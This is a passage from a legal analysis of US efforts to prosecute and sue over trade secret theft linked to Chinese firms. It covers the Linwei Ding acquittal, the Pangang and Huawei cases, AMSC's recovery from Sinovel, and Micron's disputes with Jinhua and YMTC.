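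On 20 August, Chhabria entered a judgment of acquittal on the seven espionage counts, which means he thought no reasonable jury could have convicted on the evidence. *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (Miller, 2026) reports that Chhabria called it "the rare criminal trial" in which the government had won a conviction without enough evidence on one element of the crime. He found no indication that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in the Chinese government. Chhabria wrote, as quoted by MLex, that by the last months of 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

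This last remark also suggests that the evidence from the autumn might have been too weak even if Ding had taken the files then, which is more debatable than the point about timing. A state-owned company that pays for a supercomputer gets to use it, and the seller usually knows this. Before the trial, Chhabria himself had refused to dismiss the espionage charges because Ding's company had been marketing its services to public universities and city governments.

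### No spymaster required

Chhabria had already rejected, in 2025, a reading of the law that would have required prosecutors to find an official who had directed or recruited Ding. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* could leave the impression that they needed to find one. It attributes the acquittal to a missing connection with the state, since Ding's associates were Chinese companies and not the Chinese government.

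The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, had already reached the same conclusion in *United States v. Zheng* (2024). Xiaoqing Zheng was an engineer at General Electric (GE) who designed turbine seals, the parts that stop gas or steam from leaking. He and his nephew set up companies in China to make similar seals. Zheng encrypted GE's files and hid them inside ordinary pictures, which he emailed to himself. In July 2018 he sent an email with the subject line "nice view" and 40 files hidden in a photograph of a sunrise.

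Zheng argued that the word "espionage" implied an operation a government had sponsored or coordinated. The court answered that the statute mentions the foreign government only as the party the thief means to benefit. In its view, "a volunteer spy" is no less guilty than one recruited by a government. It also held that a thief can intend to benefit both a government and himself. The jury could even have treated Zheng's own companies as foreign instrumentalities, because local governments had helped start them.

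The two cases differ in the order of events.

| | Zheng | Ding |
|---|---|---|
| Dealings with state bodies | Local officials arranged visits to his company in March 2016, and he asked them for support in January 2017 | Meetings with a state-owned investor and a government technology zone in November 2023 |
| Taking of the secrets | June 2017 to July 2018 | May 2022 to April 2023 |
| Charge at issue | Conspiracy to commit economic espionage | Economic espionage |
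| Result | The appeals court upheld the conviction | The trial judge acquitted him after the verdict |

Zheng was already seeking government money for turbine seals when he took GE's turbine files, so the jury had good reason to connect the two. Even so, it convicted him only of conspiracy, acquitted him on four other counts and could not agree on seven. Prosecutors did not charge Ding with conspiracy, which is somewhat easier to prove because they need to show only that the conspirators believed the files were trade secrets, not that they were.

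Prosecutors can cite *Zheng* to answer Chhabria's remark about making money off the Chinese government, because a defendant who wants to profit can also intend to benefit the customer. But the Second Circuit's decisions do not bind courts in California, and *Zheng* does not allow a jury to use evidence from November as proof of intent in April without some link between the two.

### Whether there was a plan from the start

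The government replied that such a link existed. Prosecutor Casey Boome told Chhabria that a reasonable jury could find that Ding had conceived the plan to work with state bodies "as far back as May 2022" and carried it out in 2023. Boome said it would be remarkable to hold that no rational juror could think Ding had his later actions in mind months earlier.

The dates are strong evidence against Boome's version, although people often act on old plans and juries may infer intent from later conduct. Ding had uploaded 55 of the 105 alleged secrets by the end of July 2022. At that point he was about to join a privately backed data-security company, and neither he nor Yuan had proposed building a supercomputer, an idea that took shape only after the release of ChatGPT.

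The argument is stronger for the secrets Ding uploaded in early 2023, when he and Yuan were planning a computing business that might well have attracted state customers, but the investors they approached were private venture capital firms. Ding broke with Yuan before making the state contacts that prosecutors relied on, so the plan he carried out in the autumn was at least partly new. One of the two policies he cited to investors in November 2023, a set of rules for generative AI, took effect only that August.

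Chhabria also thought Ding planned poorly. The August order used the words "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Adams and Brown say this ineptitude helped undermine the proof of intent. It makes an 18-month scheme to bring in the Chinese state less likely. More plausibly, Ding took the files to improve his prospects and looked for customers later, including state ones.

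Boome might have done better to argue that Ding knew his theft would benefit the state, whatever he wanted for himself, because knowledge is enough under the statute. Anyone building AI supercomputers in China could expect public bodies to be interested. But expecting public bodies to become customers falls well short of knowing that a particular theft will benefit one of them, especially before the business exists. Chhabria had also warned before the trial that a benefit to China as a country would not be enough.

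A thief who turns to a foreign state only months after the theft can therefore escape an espionage conviction unless prosecutors prove that he committed a further offence with the new intent. Moving the files to another computer may not count as a further offence, at least in Chhabria's view. One possible response to this gap in the law is to punish the use of a stolen secret as well as the taking, as some proposals would. Prosecutors could also do more under the present law by charging the later acts separately and telling the jury which intent goes with which act.

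### The sentence and the appeals

On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The maximum was ten years in prison for each theft count. Chhabria also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000.

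Federal sentencing guidelines base the recommended term for trade secret theft largely on the owner's actual or intended loss. Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). They argued that Google had lost nothing and that the guidelines recommended no more than six months. Prosecutors based their case on the loss they said Ding had intended. Chhabria had already found that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed unable to get his company off the ground, which made a large intended loss hard to prove.

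In Zheng's case, the trial judge put the intended loss at $1,058,800, which led to a recommended range of 63 to 78 months, but sentenced him to 24 months. Zheng's range under the guidelines was also higher because he meant to benefit a foreign government, so Ding's acquittal on the espionage counts probably helped him on the theft counts as well.

MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported in October 2026 that Ding was appealing his conviction and that the State Department had imposed sanctions on his business network. Prosecutors may appeal against an acquittal that a judge enters after a guilty verdict, because a higher court can restore the verdict without a second trial. The Justice Department did not say in August whether it would appeal. To succeed, it would have to persuade the appeals court that a reasonable jury could have found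 that Ding already had the Chinese state in mind when he took the files.

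## Prosecuting the companies that receive secrets: Pangang and Huawei

Prosecutors could put Linwei Ding on trial because he lived in California. A company that receives stolen secrets is usually abroad, and nobody can arrest it. The cases against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned steel group, and Huawei test whether an American court can hold a state-backed foreign company criminally liable, though neither case concerns AI. Prosecutors dropped the Pangang case in July 2026, 14 years after charging the group. In November 2026, a jury convicted Huawei of conspiring to steal trade secrets.

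### The process DuPont would not sell

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint, plastics and paper. *USA v. Pangang Group Company, Ltd* (Collins, 2025), an opinion of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, summarises the indictment's allegations about attempts to obtain the technology for making it. According to the indictment, the Chinese government in the 1990s declared the "chloride route", a clean and efficient way of making the pigment, a scientific and economic priority. It alleges that Chinese companies had not managed to develop the process themselves, and that DuPont, an American chemical company and the world's largest producer of the pigment, refused to sell or license its version to them.

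Prosecutors alleged that Chinese officials then enlisted Walter Liew, an engineer in California, who recruited DuPont employees to steal the technology. From 1998 to 2011, Liew allegedly carried out contracts worth about $28 million with the Pangang companies, according to Sidley. A jury convicted him in 2014, and he received a 15-year sentence for economic espionage. Liew dealt with state-owned companies while he supplied the secrets, so his intent to benefit a foreign instrumentality was much easier to prove than Ding's.

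In 2012, prosecutors also charged the buyers, Pangang Group Company in Sichuan province and three of its subsidiaries. It was the first prosecution of a Chinese state-owned enterprise under the Economic Espionage Act. According to the indictment, the group was controlled by the government commission that oversees state enterprises and appoints their executives. Pangang's chairman and some of its senior managers were Communist Party officials.

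The final indictment, from 2016, charged one count of conspiracy to commit economic espionage and one count of attempted economic espionage. It named the Pangang companies both as defendants and as the foreign instrumentalities that the theft was meant to benefit. This made intent simple to establish, since a company that buys secrets for its own factory means to benefit itself.

### Serving a summons abroad

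A criminal case against a company usually starts with a summons to appear in court. When prosecutors charged Pangang, Rule 4 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure required them to deliver the summons to an officer or agent of the company and mail a copy to its address in the United States. Pangang had no such address. Prosecutors tried delivering the summonses to an American affiliate. Pangang's lawyers appeared in court throughout to argue that their clients had not been properly summoned, and the district court repeatedly ruled the summonses invalid.

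The rule changed in 2016, partly because of this case. Prosecutors may now serve a company outside the United States by any means that gives it notice. A company whose lawyers appear in court to dispute a summons clearly has notice, and in 2018, six years into the argument over service, the Ninth Circuit let the government's next attempt stand.

### Why state ownership did not bring immunity

Under foreign sovereign immunity, the courts of one country generally do not judge the government of another. This protects a foreign ministry, for example, but it is less clear how far it protects companies that a government owns. The U.S. Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 gives immunity to some state-owned companies but allows suits over commercial activity.

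Pangang claimed this protection in July 2019. Prosecutors had called the companies foreign instrumentalities, which are immune under the 1976 act, so the companies argued that the indictment itself proved their immunity. If they were right, any company that counted as a foreign instrumentality under the espionage statute could claim immunity from prosecution.

The Ninth Circuit rejected the argument in 2021 because the two statutes define "instrumentality" differently. The Supreme Court later ruled that a third test, from the common law (rules judges develop through their decisions), governs immunity in criminal cases.

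| Test | What it asks about the company | Result for Pangang |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage statute | Does a foreign government substantially own, control, sponsor, manage or dominate it? | Yes, according to the indictment |
| 1976 immunity act | Is it an organ of the state, or does the state directly own most of its shares? | Not shown |
| Common law | Does it perform functions like those of a government department? | Not shown |

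Suppose a government ministry owns a holding company, which owns all the shares of a steelmaker. The steelmaker is a foreign instrumentality under the espionage statute because the ministry controls it, but not under the 1976 act, which counts only direct ownership. Pangang's parent company later offered evidence that the state had owned it directly. The prosecution's expert answered that the ownership had been indirect at the time of the indictment, and the district court again refused to dismiss the case.

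While Pangang was appealing, the Supreme Court ruled in a 2023 case about Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank, that the 1976 act gives no immunity in criminal cases. The Court left open whether the common law does. In April 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that the common law did not protect Pangang either.

Collins based the decision largely on cases from the first half of the twentieth century. In 1929, a judge refused immunity to a company that France had created to run its potash mines. In 1952, another judge granted it to the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, because Britain had set the company up to secure fuel for its navy. Immunity depended on the work the company did, however much of it the state owned. Judges in the older cases had also reasoned that a corporation is legally separate from its shareholders, and that immunity would give state-owned companies an unfair advantage over private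 competitors. Pangang, which made steel and other metals, looked like "an ordinary commercial enterprise".

The companies also argued that espionage is something governments do, and that this theft had served a public goal of the Chinese state. Collins replied that not all espionage is an act of state. In an earlier case, the Ninth Circuit had treated Qatar's alleged hacking of its critics as the kind of act only a state performs. Stealing a competitor's trade secrets to compete against it is different, because a private company could do it too. The theft did not become an act of state because it advanced Chinese economic policy. In Ding's case, Judge Chhabria had reasoned similarly about benefits to China as a country.

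The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Ninth Circuit Addresses Common Law Immunity from Criminal Prosecution* explains that the Second Circuit had reached the same result for Halkbank by asking whether the bank's conduct was commercial. Both courts also gave weight to the government's decision to prosecute, which they took to mean that the government judged the defendant had no immunity. *Foreign Sovereign Entities Should Heed 9th Circ. IP Ruling* (Boccuzzi and Yelovich, 2025) advises other state-controlled companies to assess whether they would qualify for immunity. Yelovich had argued the Pangang appeal for the government.

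### Six days from trial to dismissal

The trial opened on 7 July 2026. It was due to last a month, according to Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial*. On 13 July, the government asked to dismiss the charges with prejudice, which means it can never bring them again. District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley agreed the same day.

The government gave no reason. Sidley points to the difficulty of proving what people in two countries did decades ago. That may be why, but prosecutors knew how old their evidence was before the trial began, and a jury had already convicted Liew over the same technology. A diplomatic motive is also possible, although there is no public evidence of one. The government took Huawei to trial two months later, so it had probably not decided to stop prosecuting Chinese companies.

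The appeals court's rulings on immunity and the new rule on serving a summons remain in force. But the companies accused of buying the secrets received no penalty, while Liew was sentenced to 15 years in prison for selling them.

### The case against Huawei

The Huawei case began in 2018 with accusations that the company had lied to banks about its business in Iran. In 2020, prosecutors added charges of racketeering conspiracy and conspiracy to steal trade secrets, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, announced. They did not charge Huawei with economic espionage, although the word "espionage" appears in The Jerusalem Post's headline *Chinese tech giant Huawei convicted in US over Iran sanctions, espionage, fraud*. Without that charge, they did not have to prove that the company meant to benefit the Chinese state or settle how far the state controls Huawei, which describes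 itself as a private company owned by its employees.

The alleged thefts all involved older technology. Prosecutors said Huawei had sold routers containing source code copied from Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, and that a Huawei worker had taken part of a robot from a laboratory at the phone company T-Mobile so that it could be photographed and measured. They also relied on the night-time photographs from the 2004 trade show. *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026) lists Motorola Solutions, Quintel and Fujitsu among the other victims in court records.

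On 24 November 2026, a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts after a trial that began in September. The jury also convicted three subsidiaries, two of them American, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations* (2026). Besides the trade secret conspiracy, the convictions covered bank and wire fraud, violations of the sanctions on Iran, and conspiracies to defraud the United States and to launder money.

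The jury acquitted Huawei of conspiracy to obstruct justice and of racketeering conspiracy, the most serious charge. Racketeering law, which was designed for organised crime, would have let prosecutors treat the thefts, the frauds and the sanctions violations as parts of one criminal enterprise.

Both sides have claimed more than the verdict supports. A senior Justice Department official said Huawei had "built its global empire on a foundation of fraud, theft, and deception", but the jury acquitted the company of racketeering, the charge closest to that description. Huawei said the acquittal confirmed that the allegations had no factual basis. An acquittal means only that the jury had a reasonable doubt, and this jury convicted the company on ten other counts.

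The verdict also does not establish which of the alleged thefts took place. To convict on the conspiracy count, jurors had to find that Huawei had joined an agreement to steal trade secrets and that a member had taken a step to carry it out. They did not have to accept every episode prosecutors described.

Huawei's lawyer, Brian Heberlig, argued that a few of the company's more than 200,000 employees had done wrong, and that the company had reprimanded or dismissed those it caught. When the Cisco code was discovered more than two decades ago, he said, Huawei recalled the routers it had sold in the United States. These arguments may persuade a judge to reduce the penalty, but they are a limited defence because, under American law, a company is generally guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

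Heberlig also said much of the supposedly stolen material was already public. That would be a strong defence against a charge of completed theft, but a weaker one against a charge of conspiracy, which usually depends on what the conspirators believed. He added that Huawei had paid billions of dollars in licence fees, 75% of it to American companies. The payments count against the claim that Huawei owes its success to theft, though a company can pay for some technology and steal other technology.

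### The penalty and what it could change

Huawei's sentencing is set for 14 September 2027. The judge, Ann Donnelly, can fine the company and order it to forfeit its gains and compensate its victims. Before then, Huawei can ask her to overturn the verdict, as Chhabria partly overturned Ding's. Heberlig has said the company expects to appeal.

Sisak and Neumeister report that the penalties could reach billions of dollars. Most of that would probably have to come from the fraud and sanctions counts. The trade secret theft statute capped fines for organisations at a flat $5 million until 2016, more than ten years after the Cisco and trade show episodes. Prosecutors could seek more under a general federal rule that allows a fine of twice the gain or loss from a crime, but they would have to prove the amount.

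Huawei could afford a large fine. Its 2025 revenue was about $126 billion (Ganglani, 2026, *Huawei convicted on 10 counts in U.S. trial*), so a $2 billion penalty would equal about six days' revenue. Collecting the money could be harder. The court can reach Huawei's American subsidiaries, but the company has been unable to sell equipment to American phone networks for years and may have few other assets in the country.

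The United States had already imposed a more serious restriction on Huawei without waiting for a trial. In 2019, the Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, which names foreign parties that exporters need a licence to supply. A year later it extended the controls to some foreign-made products that depend on American technology. Huawei kept growing and now makes the Ascend chips, China's main domestic alternative to chips from the American company Nvidia. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told Ganglani that the verdict would probably make Beijing more determined to support Huawei.

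*Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival* (Frank, 2026) covers the theft case alongside the rise of Huawei's chip business. But the alleged thefts concerned telecoms and phone-testing equipment, so the verdict is not evidence that Huawei stole the technology in its AI chips.

No individual stood trial with the company. Canada had arrested Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, in December 2018 at the request of the United States, which accused her of misleading a bank about Iran. She returned to China in 2021 under a deal with prosecutors, in an exchange that also freed two Canadians held by China. Arresting an executive puts far more pressure on a company than sending it a summons, but this arrest did Canada serious harm.

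### Why one case reached a verdict

| | Pangang | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Main charge over secrets | Conspiracy and attempt to commit economic espionage | Conspiracy to steal trade secrets |
| From first charges to outcome | 14 years | About 8 years, or 6 from the addition of the trade secret charge |
| Presence in the United States | No address at which to serve the parent group | Two American subsidiaries, both convicted |
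| Outcome | Dismissal during the trial | Guilty on 10 of 12 counts |
| Penalty within reach | None | Possibly billions of dollars, mostly for other crimes |
| Effect on the technology | The companies kept what they had learned | No sign that Huawei has lost any technology |

The early stages of the Huawei case were easier because prosecutors could serve its American subsidiaries in the ordinary way. It also helped that prosecutors in Brooklyn chose charges that avoided any argument about the Chinese state, and that their fraud and sanctions counts did not depend on proving a theft. The record against other companies is also mixed. In a case over memory chips, the Taiwanese firm UMC pleaded guilty and paid a fine, but a judge acquitted its Chinese partner, Fujian Jinhua.

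Even a conviction on both counts might have cost Pangang little. The alleged conduct ended in 2011, when the maximum fine for espionage was a flat $10 million a count, so the statute would have limited the total to $20 million, less than the value of Liew's contracts. Prosecutors could have sought more under the general rule that bases fines on gain or loss, but Pangang's engineers would still have known how to build the plant.

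### A prosecution over stolen model weights

Suppose an employee of a Californian AI laboratory copies the weights of its best model for a Chinese AI company in which the state owns a controlling share. If prosecutors charged the company today, they could serve it by any means that gave it notice. They could cite the Pangang rulings against a claim of immunity, since a company that sells AI services is not doing the work of a ministry. They could also treat the company as a foreign instrumentality to avoid the intent problem that defeated them in Ding's case. If state control were hard to prove, they could charge theft alone, as they did with Huawei.

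Immunity could still protect a company that worked mainly for the armed forces. A laboratory that the state set up to build models for its army would resemble the oil company that fuelled the British navy. If an intelligence agency took the weights to use in its own cyberattacks, the theft would also look more like an act of state than Pangang's did. Immunity may therefore make the thefts that matter most for national security the hardest to prosecute.

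Prosecutors would also need evidence from China. They might use the laboratory's logs to prove what the employee copied, but they would still have to show that the company received the file and knew it was stolen. If the company published its model, comparing its weights with the stolen ones could settle whether it received the file. If it kept the model on its own servers, an American court would have no practical way to make it hand over a copy. Proposals to punish anyone who knowingly benefits from a stolen secret would not remove this difficulty.

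The company might not appear in court. Pangang and Huawei both hired American lawyers and fought their cases, but a company with no business in the United States has less reason to do so. If a company ignores a valid summons, Rule 4 allows the judge to take "any action authorized by United States law" but does not specify which actions qualify. American courts do not normally start a criminal trial without the defendant, so the charges could stay open for years, as they have for the Chinese army officers indicted in 2014.

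The maximum fine would be much larger than in Pangang's case, because it now rises with the value of what was stolen. A company with American customers or bank accounts would have to take that seriously, but one operating only in China could refuse to pay.

Even a successful prosecution would come too late to affect the use of the stolen weights. They would lose most of their value within months, and at the pace of the Huawei case, the jury would reach a verdict at least six years after the charge.

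## Suing for the loss: Micron and American Superconductor

A criminal fine goes to the government, so a company that loses its secrets to a foreign competitor has to seek compensation another way. American Superconductor (AMSC), which made control software for wind turbines, spent years suing in China, then recovered about a tenth of its loss when an American court sentenced the thief. Micron, the only American maker of memory chips, settled with the two companies it accused of theft, on confidential terms.

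### Sinovel and the turbine code

AMSC's largest customer was Sinovel, a state-backed Chinese turbine maker. Sinovel accounted for more than 70% of AMSC's revenue, as Lyons (2026) noted in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*. Lyons is a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps companies counter economic espionage.

By March 2011, Sinovel had agreed to buy more than $800 million of products and services from AMSC. Two Sinovel managers persuaded Dejan Karabasevic, who ran an engineering department at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary, to steal the source code that regulates the flow of electricity from a turbine to the grid. According to WGBH's *It was a company with a lot of promise* (2018), prosecutors alleged that Sinovel gave him a $1.7 million contract, which roughly doubled his salary. He copied the code from a computer in Wisconsin on 7 March. On 31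 March, Sinovel refused AMSC's next shipment. AMSC lost more than $1 billion in market value and almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce.

AMSC discovered the theft in June, and Karabasevic pleaded guilty in Austria that September. The same month, AMSC opened four cases in China, seeking more than $1.2 billion in total (AMSC, 2012). More than six years later, in February 2018, AMSC updated investors on the cases.

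| Case in China | Amount AMSC sought | Position in February 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitration over unpaid and refused goods | $75 million for past shipments, and completion of contracts worth $707 million | Still in technical review |
| Trade secrets, Beijing | $446 million | Undecided |
| Software copyright, Beijing | $6 million | Dismissed in 2015 for lack of evidence, appeal undecided |
| Software copyright, Hainan | $0.2 million | Dismissed in 2015 for lack of evidence, appeal dismissed in 2016 |

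The two copyright suits began with a dispute over whether they belonged in arbitration. China's Supreme People's Court sided with AMSC, Windtech International reported, but the first hearings on the substance did not take place until autumn 2014. In the arbitration, Sinovel demanded about $200 million from AMSC for allegedly faulty goods.

The Beijing court dismissed the copyright suit even though Karabasevic had confessed. AMSC also had to show what software Sinovel's turbines were running, and his plea did not prove that. American prosecutors, who charged Sinovel in 2013, could prove it because Sinovel had installed the copied software in several turbines in Massachusetts, and the American builders of those turbines helped the investigation. In January 2018, a jury in Wisconsin convicted Sinovel of conspiracy, trade secret theft and wire fraud.

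### What the $59 million was

The court fined Sinovel $1.5 million, according to the Justice Department's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*. The $59 million that Lyons described to the Senate as the fine included $57.5 million in restitution to AMSC, an amount the two companies had agreed on. Sinovel owed another $850,000 to other victims.

The judge put AMSC's loss at more than $550 million, over nine times what the company recovered. The Justice Department called $1.5 million the statutory maximum fine. That matches the general federal limit for organisations of $500,000 on each of three counts, although the theft statute then allowed $5 million. Under the general rule that bases fines on gain or loss, the maximum could have exceeded $1.1 billion.

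The settlement agreement attached to AMSC's *Form 8-K* (2018) makes the recovery look smaller still. It describes both instalments as overdue payments, and they totalled less than the $75 million AMSC had claimed for goods already shipped. AMSC gave Sinovel a free licence to keep using and modifying the stolen control software, so the continued turbine production that Lyons complains about had AMSC's permission from July 2018. AMSC also dropped its Chinese cases, paid its own legal costs and agreed to ask the Justice Department to consider dropping the charges against the two managers.

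AMSC (2018) announced in December that Sinovel had paid the last instalment, nearly eight years after the theft. Sinovel might well have ignored the order, since prosecutors had said that it "fled from the United States" in 2013, according to BloombergQuint's *Sinovel Must Pay $59 Million as Punishment in Trade Secrets Case*. But paying ended its probation, secured the licence and removed a $446 million claim that was still before a Chinese court. AMSC's lawsuits in China never won it any money directly, but they probably gave it something to bargain with.

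### Micron, UMC and Fujian Jinhua

In 2016, the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC agreed to develop DRAM, the working memory of computers and AI servers, for Fujian Jinhua, a new company owned by the Chinese state. Engineers who had left Micron's Taiwanese business for UMC brought Micron files with them. According to Micron's *Petition for a Writ of Mandamus* (2025), the files included three "Traveler Presentations", confidential documents about how Micron makes one generation of its chips.

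UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in October 2020 and agreed to pay a $60 million fine and help prosecute Jinhua. Micron probably lost far less than the $8.75 billion that Lyons compares with the fine. Lyons cites that figure as the upper end of Micron's own estimate of its losses, which would make the fine less than 1% of the damage. But when the Justice Department announced the charges in 2018, it gave $8.75 billion as the most the secrets could be worth. The owner of a secret loses its full value only if it can no longer profit from it, and Micron kept selling DRAM. The Commerce Department also cut Jinhua off from American equipment in 2018, before mass production began.

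Jinhua went to trial. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*, District Judge Maxine Chesney heard the case without a jury and acquitted the company in February 2024 because prosecutors had failed to prove that it misappropriated Micron's data. Lyons's account omits the acquittal. UMC's plea covered only its own conduct, so prosecutors still had to prove what Jinhua, its Chinese partner, had received and known.

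Micron had sued UMC and Jinhua in California in December 2017. A month later, they sued Micron in China for patent infringement, and in July 2018 a court in Fuzhou temporarily barred two Micron subsidiaries from selling 26 products there. Micron settled with UMC in November 2021 for an undisclosed payment, and with Jinhua in December 2023, two months before the acquittal.

UMC had American customers and shares listed in New York, so it had good reason to settle. Micron was under pressure too because it had sales in China to protect. In May 2023, China's internet regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products. There is no public evidence that the ban led to the settlement with Jinhua, but a company deciding whether to sue a Chinese competitor has to consider that kind of risk.

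### Why most suits fail, and why Motorola's succeeded

Lyons calls the Defend Trade Secrets Act "practically useless" against Chinese state-backed companies. An American court needs jurisdiction over the defendant, which usually requires the defendant to have done something in the United States connected with the claim. A company that receives a stolen file in Shenzhen and sells only to Chinese customers may not have.

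If the court has jurisdiction, the plaintiff needs evidence. In American civil cases, each side must hand over relevant documents before trial, a process called discovery. But Chinese law forbids companies from giving a foreign court data stored in China unless officials approve. A judge can penalise a defendant for withholding documents, but the penalty matters only if the defendant has something to lose in the United States. If the defendant never appears, the plaintiff can win by default but may have nothing to collect. Lyons estimates that these suits cost millions of dollars and take years. AMSC had to pay for its suit just after losing the customer that provided most of its revenue.

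Motorola Solutions overcame most of these obstacles in its suit against Hytera. Hytera had American subsidiaries and customers, and it came to court to defend them. In 2020 a Chicago jury awarded Motorola $764.6 million. The courts later reduced the total, but in 2024 an appeals court upheld $407.4 million under the Defend Trade Secrets Act. Of this, $135.8 million was Hytera's profit on worldwide sales since the act took effect in May 2016, and the rest was a punitive award of twice that amount. The foreign sales counted because Hytera had appeared at American trade shows.

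The award was hard to collect. Hytera's American subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy about three months after the verdict. In April 2024, the trial judge banned Hytera from selling two-way radios anywhere in the world and fined it $1 million a day for defying her order not to pursue a related lawsuit in China. Hytera moved to drop the Chinese suit within days, and the appeals court suspended the ban. The judge could pressure Hytera this way only because the company wanted to keep its customers outside China.

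Calling such lawsuits "practically useless" is therefore too strong when the defendant has a large business abroad. A Chinese AI company that sells access to its models in the United States and Europe would be in a position like Hytera's, but a laboratory that serves only Chinese customers would be almost impossible to sue successfully in an American court.

### The 73 pages

A company that is sued can also be forced to disclose its secrets. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which the Chinese government helped launch in 2016, makes 3D NAND, the flash memory that stores data in phones and data centres. In November 2023, a year after the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, YMTC sued Micron in California for infringing its patents. Micron argued that YMTC had risen so quickly by recruiting Micron's engineers and misappropriating its secrets, according to Crouch (2025).

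To prove infringement, YMTC's lawyers had to show how Micron makes its chips. They asked Micron to print 73 pages of the Traveler for its newest NAND product, and Micron offered 15. Micron said fewer than a dozen of its 50,000 employees had full access to this material. In December 2024, a magistrate judge ordered Micron to print all 73. The district judge and the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, let the order stand, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Won’t Stop Chinese Firm From Reviewing Micron’s Code* (2025).

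The court orders reproduced in Micron's *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Mandamus* (2025) contradict Lyons's statement to the Senate that American courts had "enforced the theft". The printouts were for YMTC's outside lawyers. No YMTC employee may see them under the protective order, a set of rules for confidential evidence that Micron had agreed to. The lawyers must lock the pages away, record everyone who inspects them and destroy copies they no longer need. The order allows up to 1,500 printed pages, with no more than 30 consecutive pages, and the longest run YMTC requested was 11 pages.

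Such an order gives lawyers and experts strong reasons to obey, since a leak could bring court sanctions and end their careers. But it cannot make a page secret again once someone has photographed it, and a fine on an American law firm would not stop engineers in China from using what they had read. An expert who destroys the pages still remembers what was in them. The Federal Circuit regarded Micron's fear of a leak as speculation, which is fair because Micron had no evidence against these particular lawyers.

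Micron had a better argument about necessity. The protective order allowed printing only where it was "reasonably necessary" to prepare the case, and YMTC's lawyers could already read the code on a secure computer. Micron pointed out that YMTC had not yet scheduled any depositions and had asked for less than a tenth as many pages for earlier products. The judges treated the modest size of the request as a sign that the pages were needed, but a small request can still be unnecessary.

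The same procedure would be riskier for an AI developer, because the main ideas in a training recipe might fit on far fewer than 73 pages and an expert could easily remember them.

### A faster way to challenge patents

In March 2025, the California court paused YMTC's suits while the Patent Office reviewed the patents, according to a case summary by ExParte. That October, YMTC sued in Texas over eight more patents, according to Bloomberg Law's *Micron Suit Expands Memory Patent Fight With Chinese Competitor* (2025). In September 2026, a Munich court held that Micron had infringed two of YMTC's German utility models, a simpler kind of patent, and granted injunctions, as TechNode reported in *Yangtze Memory wins first substantive injunction in 3D NAND patent fight* (2026). Micron has appealed, according to Uko's *China's YMTC wins patent battle against Micron in ongoing 3-year legal war* (2026).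 In a new suit, Micron alleges that former employees helped YMTC patent Micron's technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron lawsuit claims Chinese memory maker YMTC poached its engineers*.

If that allegation is true, YMTC is suing Micron over Micron's own inventions. Lyons proposes a new Patent Office procedure for such cases. A company would record its secrets in advance with a reliable timestamp. If a competitor later patented one, the company could show its records to a tribunal in private. The patent holder would then have to prove that it had developed the invention independently, and the tribunal would have to decide within twelve months. The existing procedure for reviewing patents, inter partes review, doesn't admit evidence of trade secrets. Federal courts do, but Lyons says they take three to five years and cost each side $3 million to $10 million.

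Micron has already had some success with inter partes review. It filed 25 petitions against YMTC's patents between April 2024 and January 2025, according to ip fray's *Yangtze Memory urges U.S. district court to lift stay*. The tribunal cancelled all nine claims it reviewed in one patent, all 19 in a second and one of three in a third, according to Patexia's *Micron Technology, Inc. et al. v. Yangtze Memory Technologies Company, Ltd*. Each decision came about 18 months after filing, so the new procedure would save roughly half a year.

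The procedure's main advantage would be that it accepts evidence that inter partes review does not. Inter partes review can cancel a patent only on the basis of earlier patents and publications, and a well-kept secret appears in neither. One problem with the proposal is that a timestamp proves that Micron had an idea first, but not that YMTC took it. If a timestamp alone shifted the burden of proof, any company that independently reached the same result would have to prove that it had not stolen the idea, perhaps from ten-year-old laboratory notes. Congress could require some evidence of access before the burden shifts, such as a former Micron engineer among the named inventors.

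The tribunal would also have to show Micron's records to YMTC's lawyers under a protective order, because the lawyers could not answer evidence they had not seen. Micron would then run the same risk it fought to avoid over the 73 pages. Winning would not restore the secret, because the patent has already made it public, and an American decision would not cancel the German rights behind the Munich injunctions.

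The Patent Office has made it harder for YMTC to challenge patents through the existing procedure. In January 2026, the office's director rejected YMTC's challenges to two Micron patents because YMTC had not clearly explained whether the Chinese government controlled it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Patent Chief Rejects Chinese Firm’s Challenge Over Micron Chips* (2026).

### Enforcing judgments in other countries

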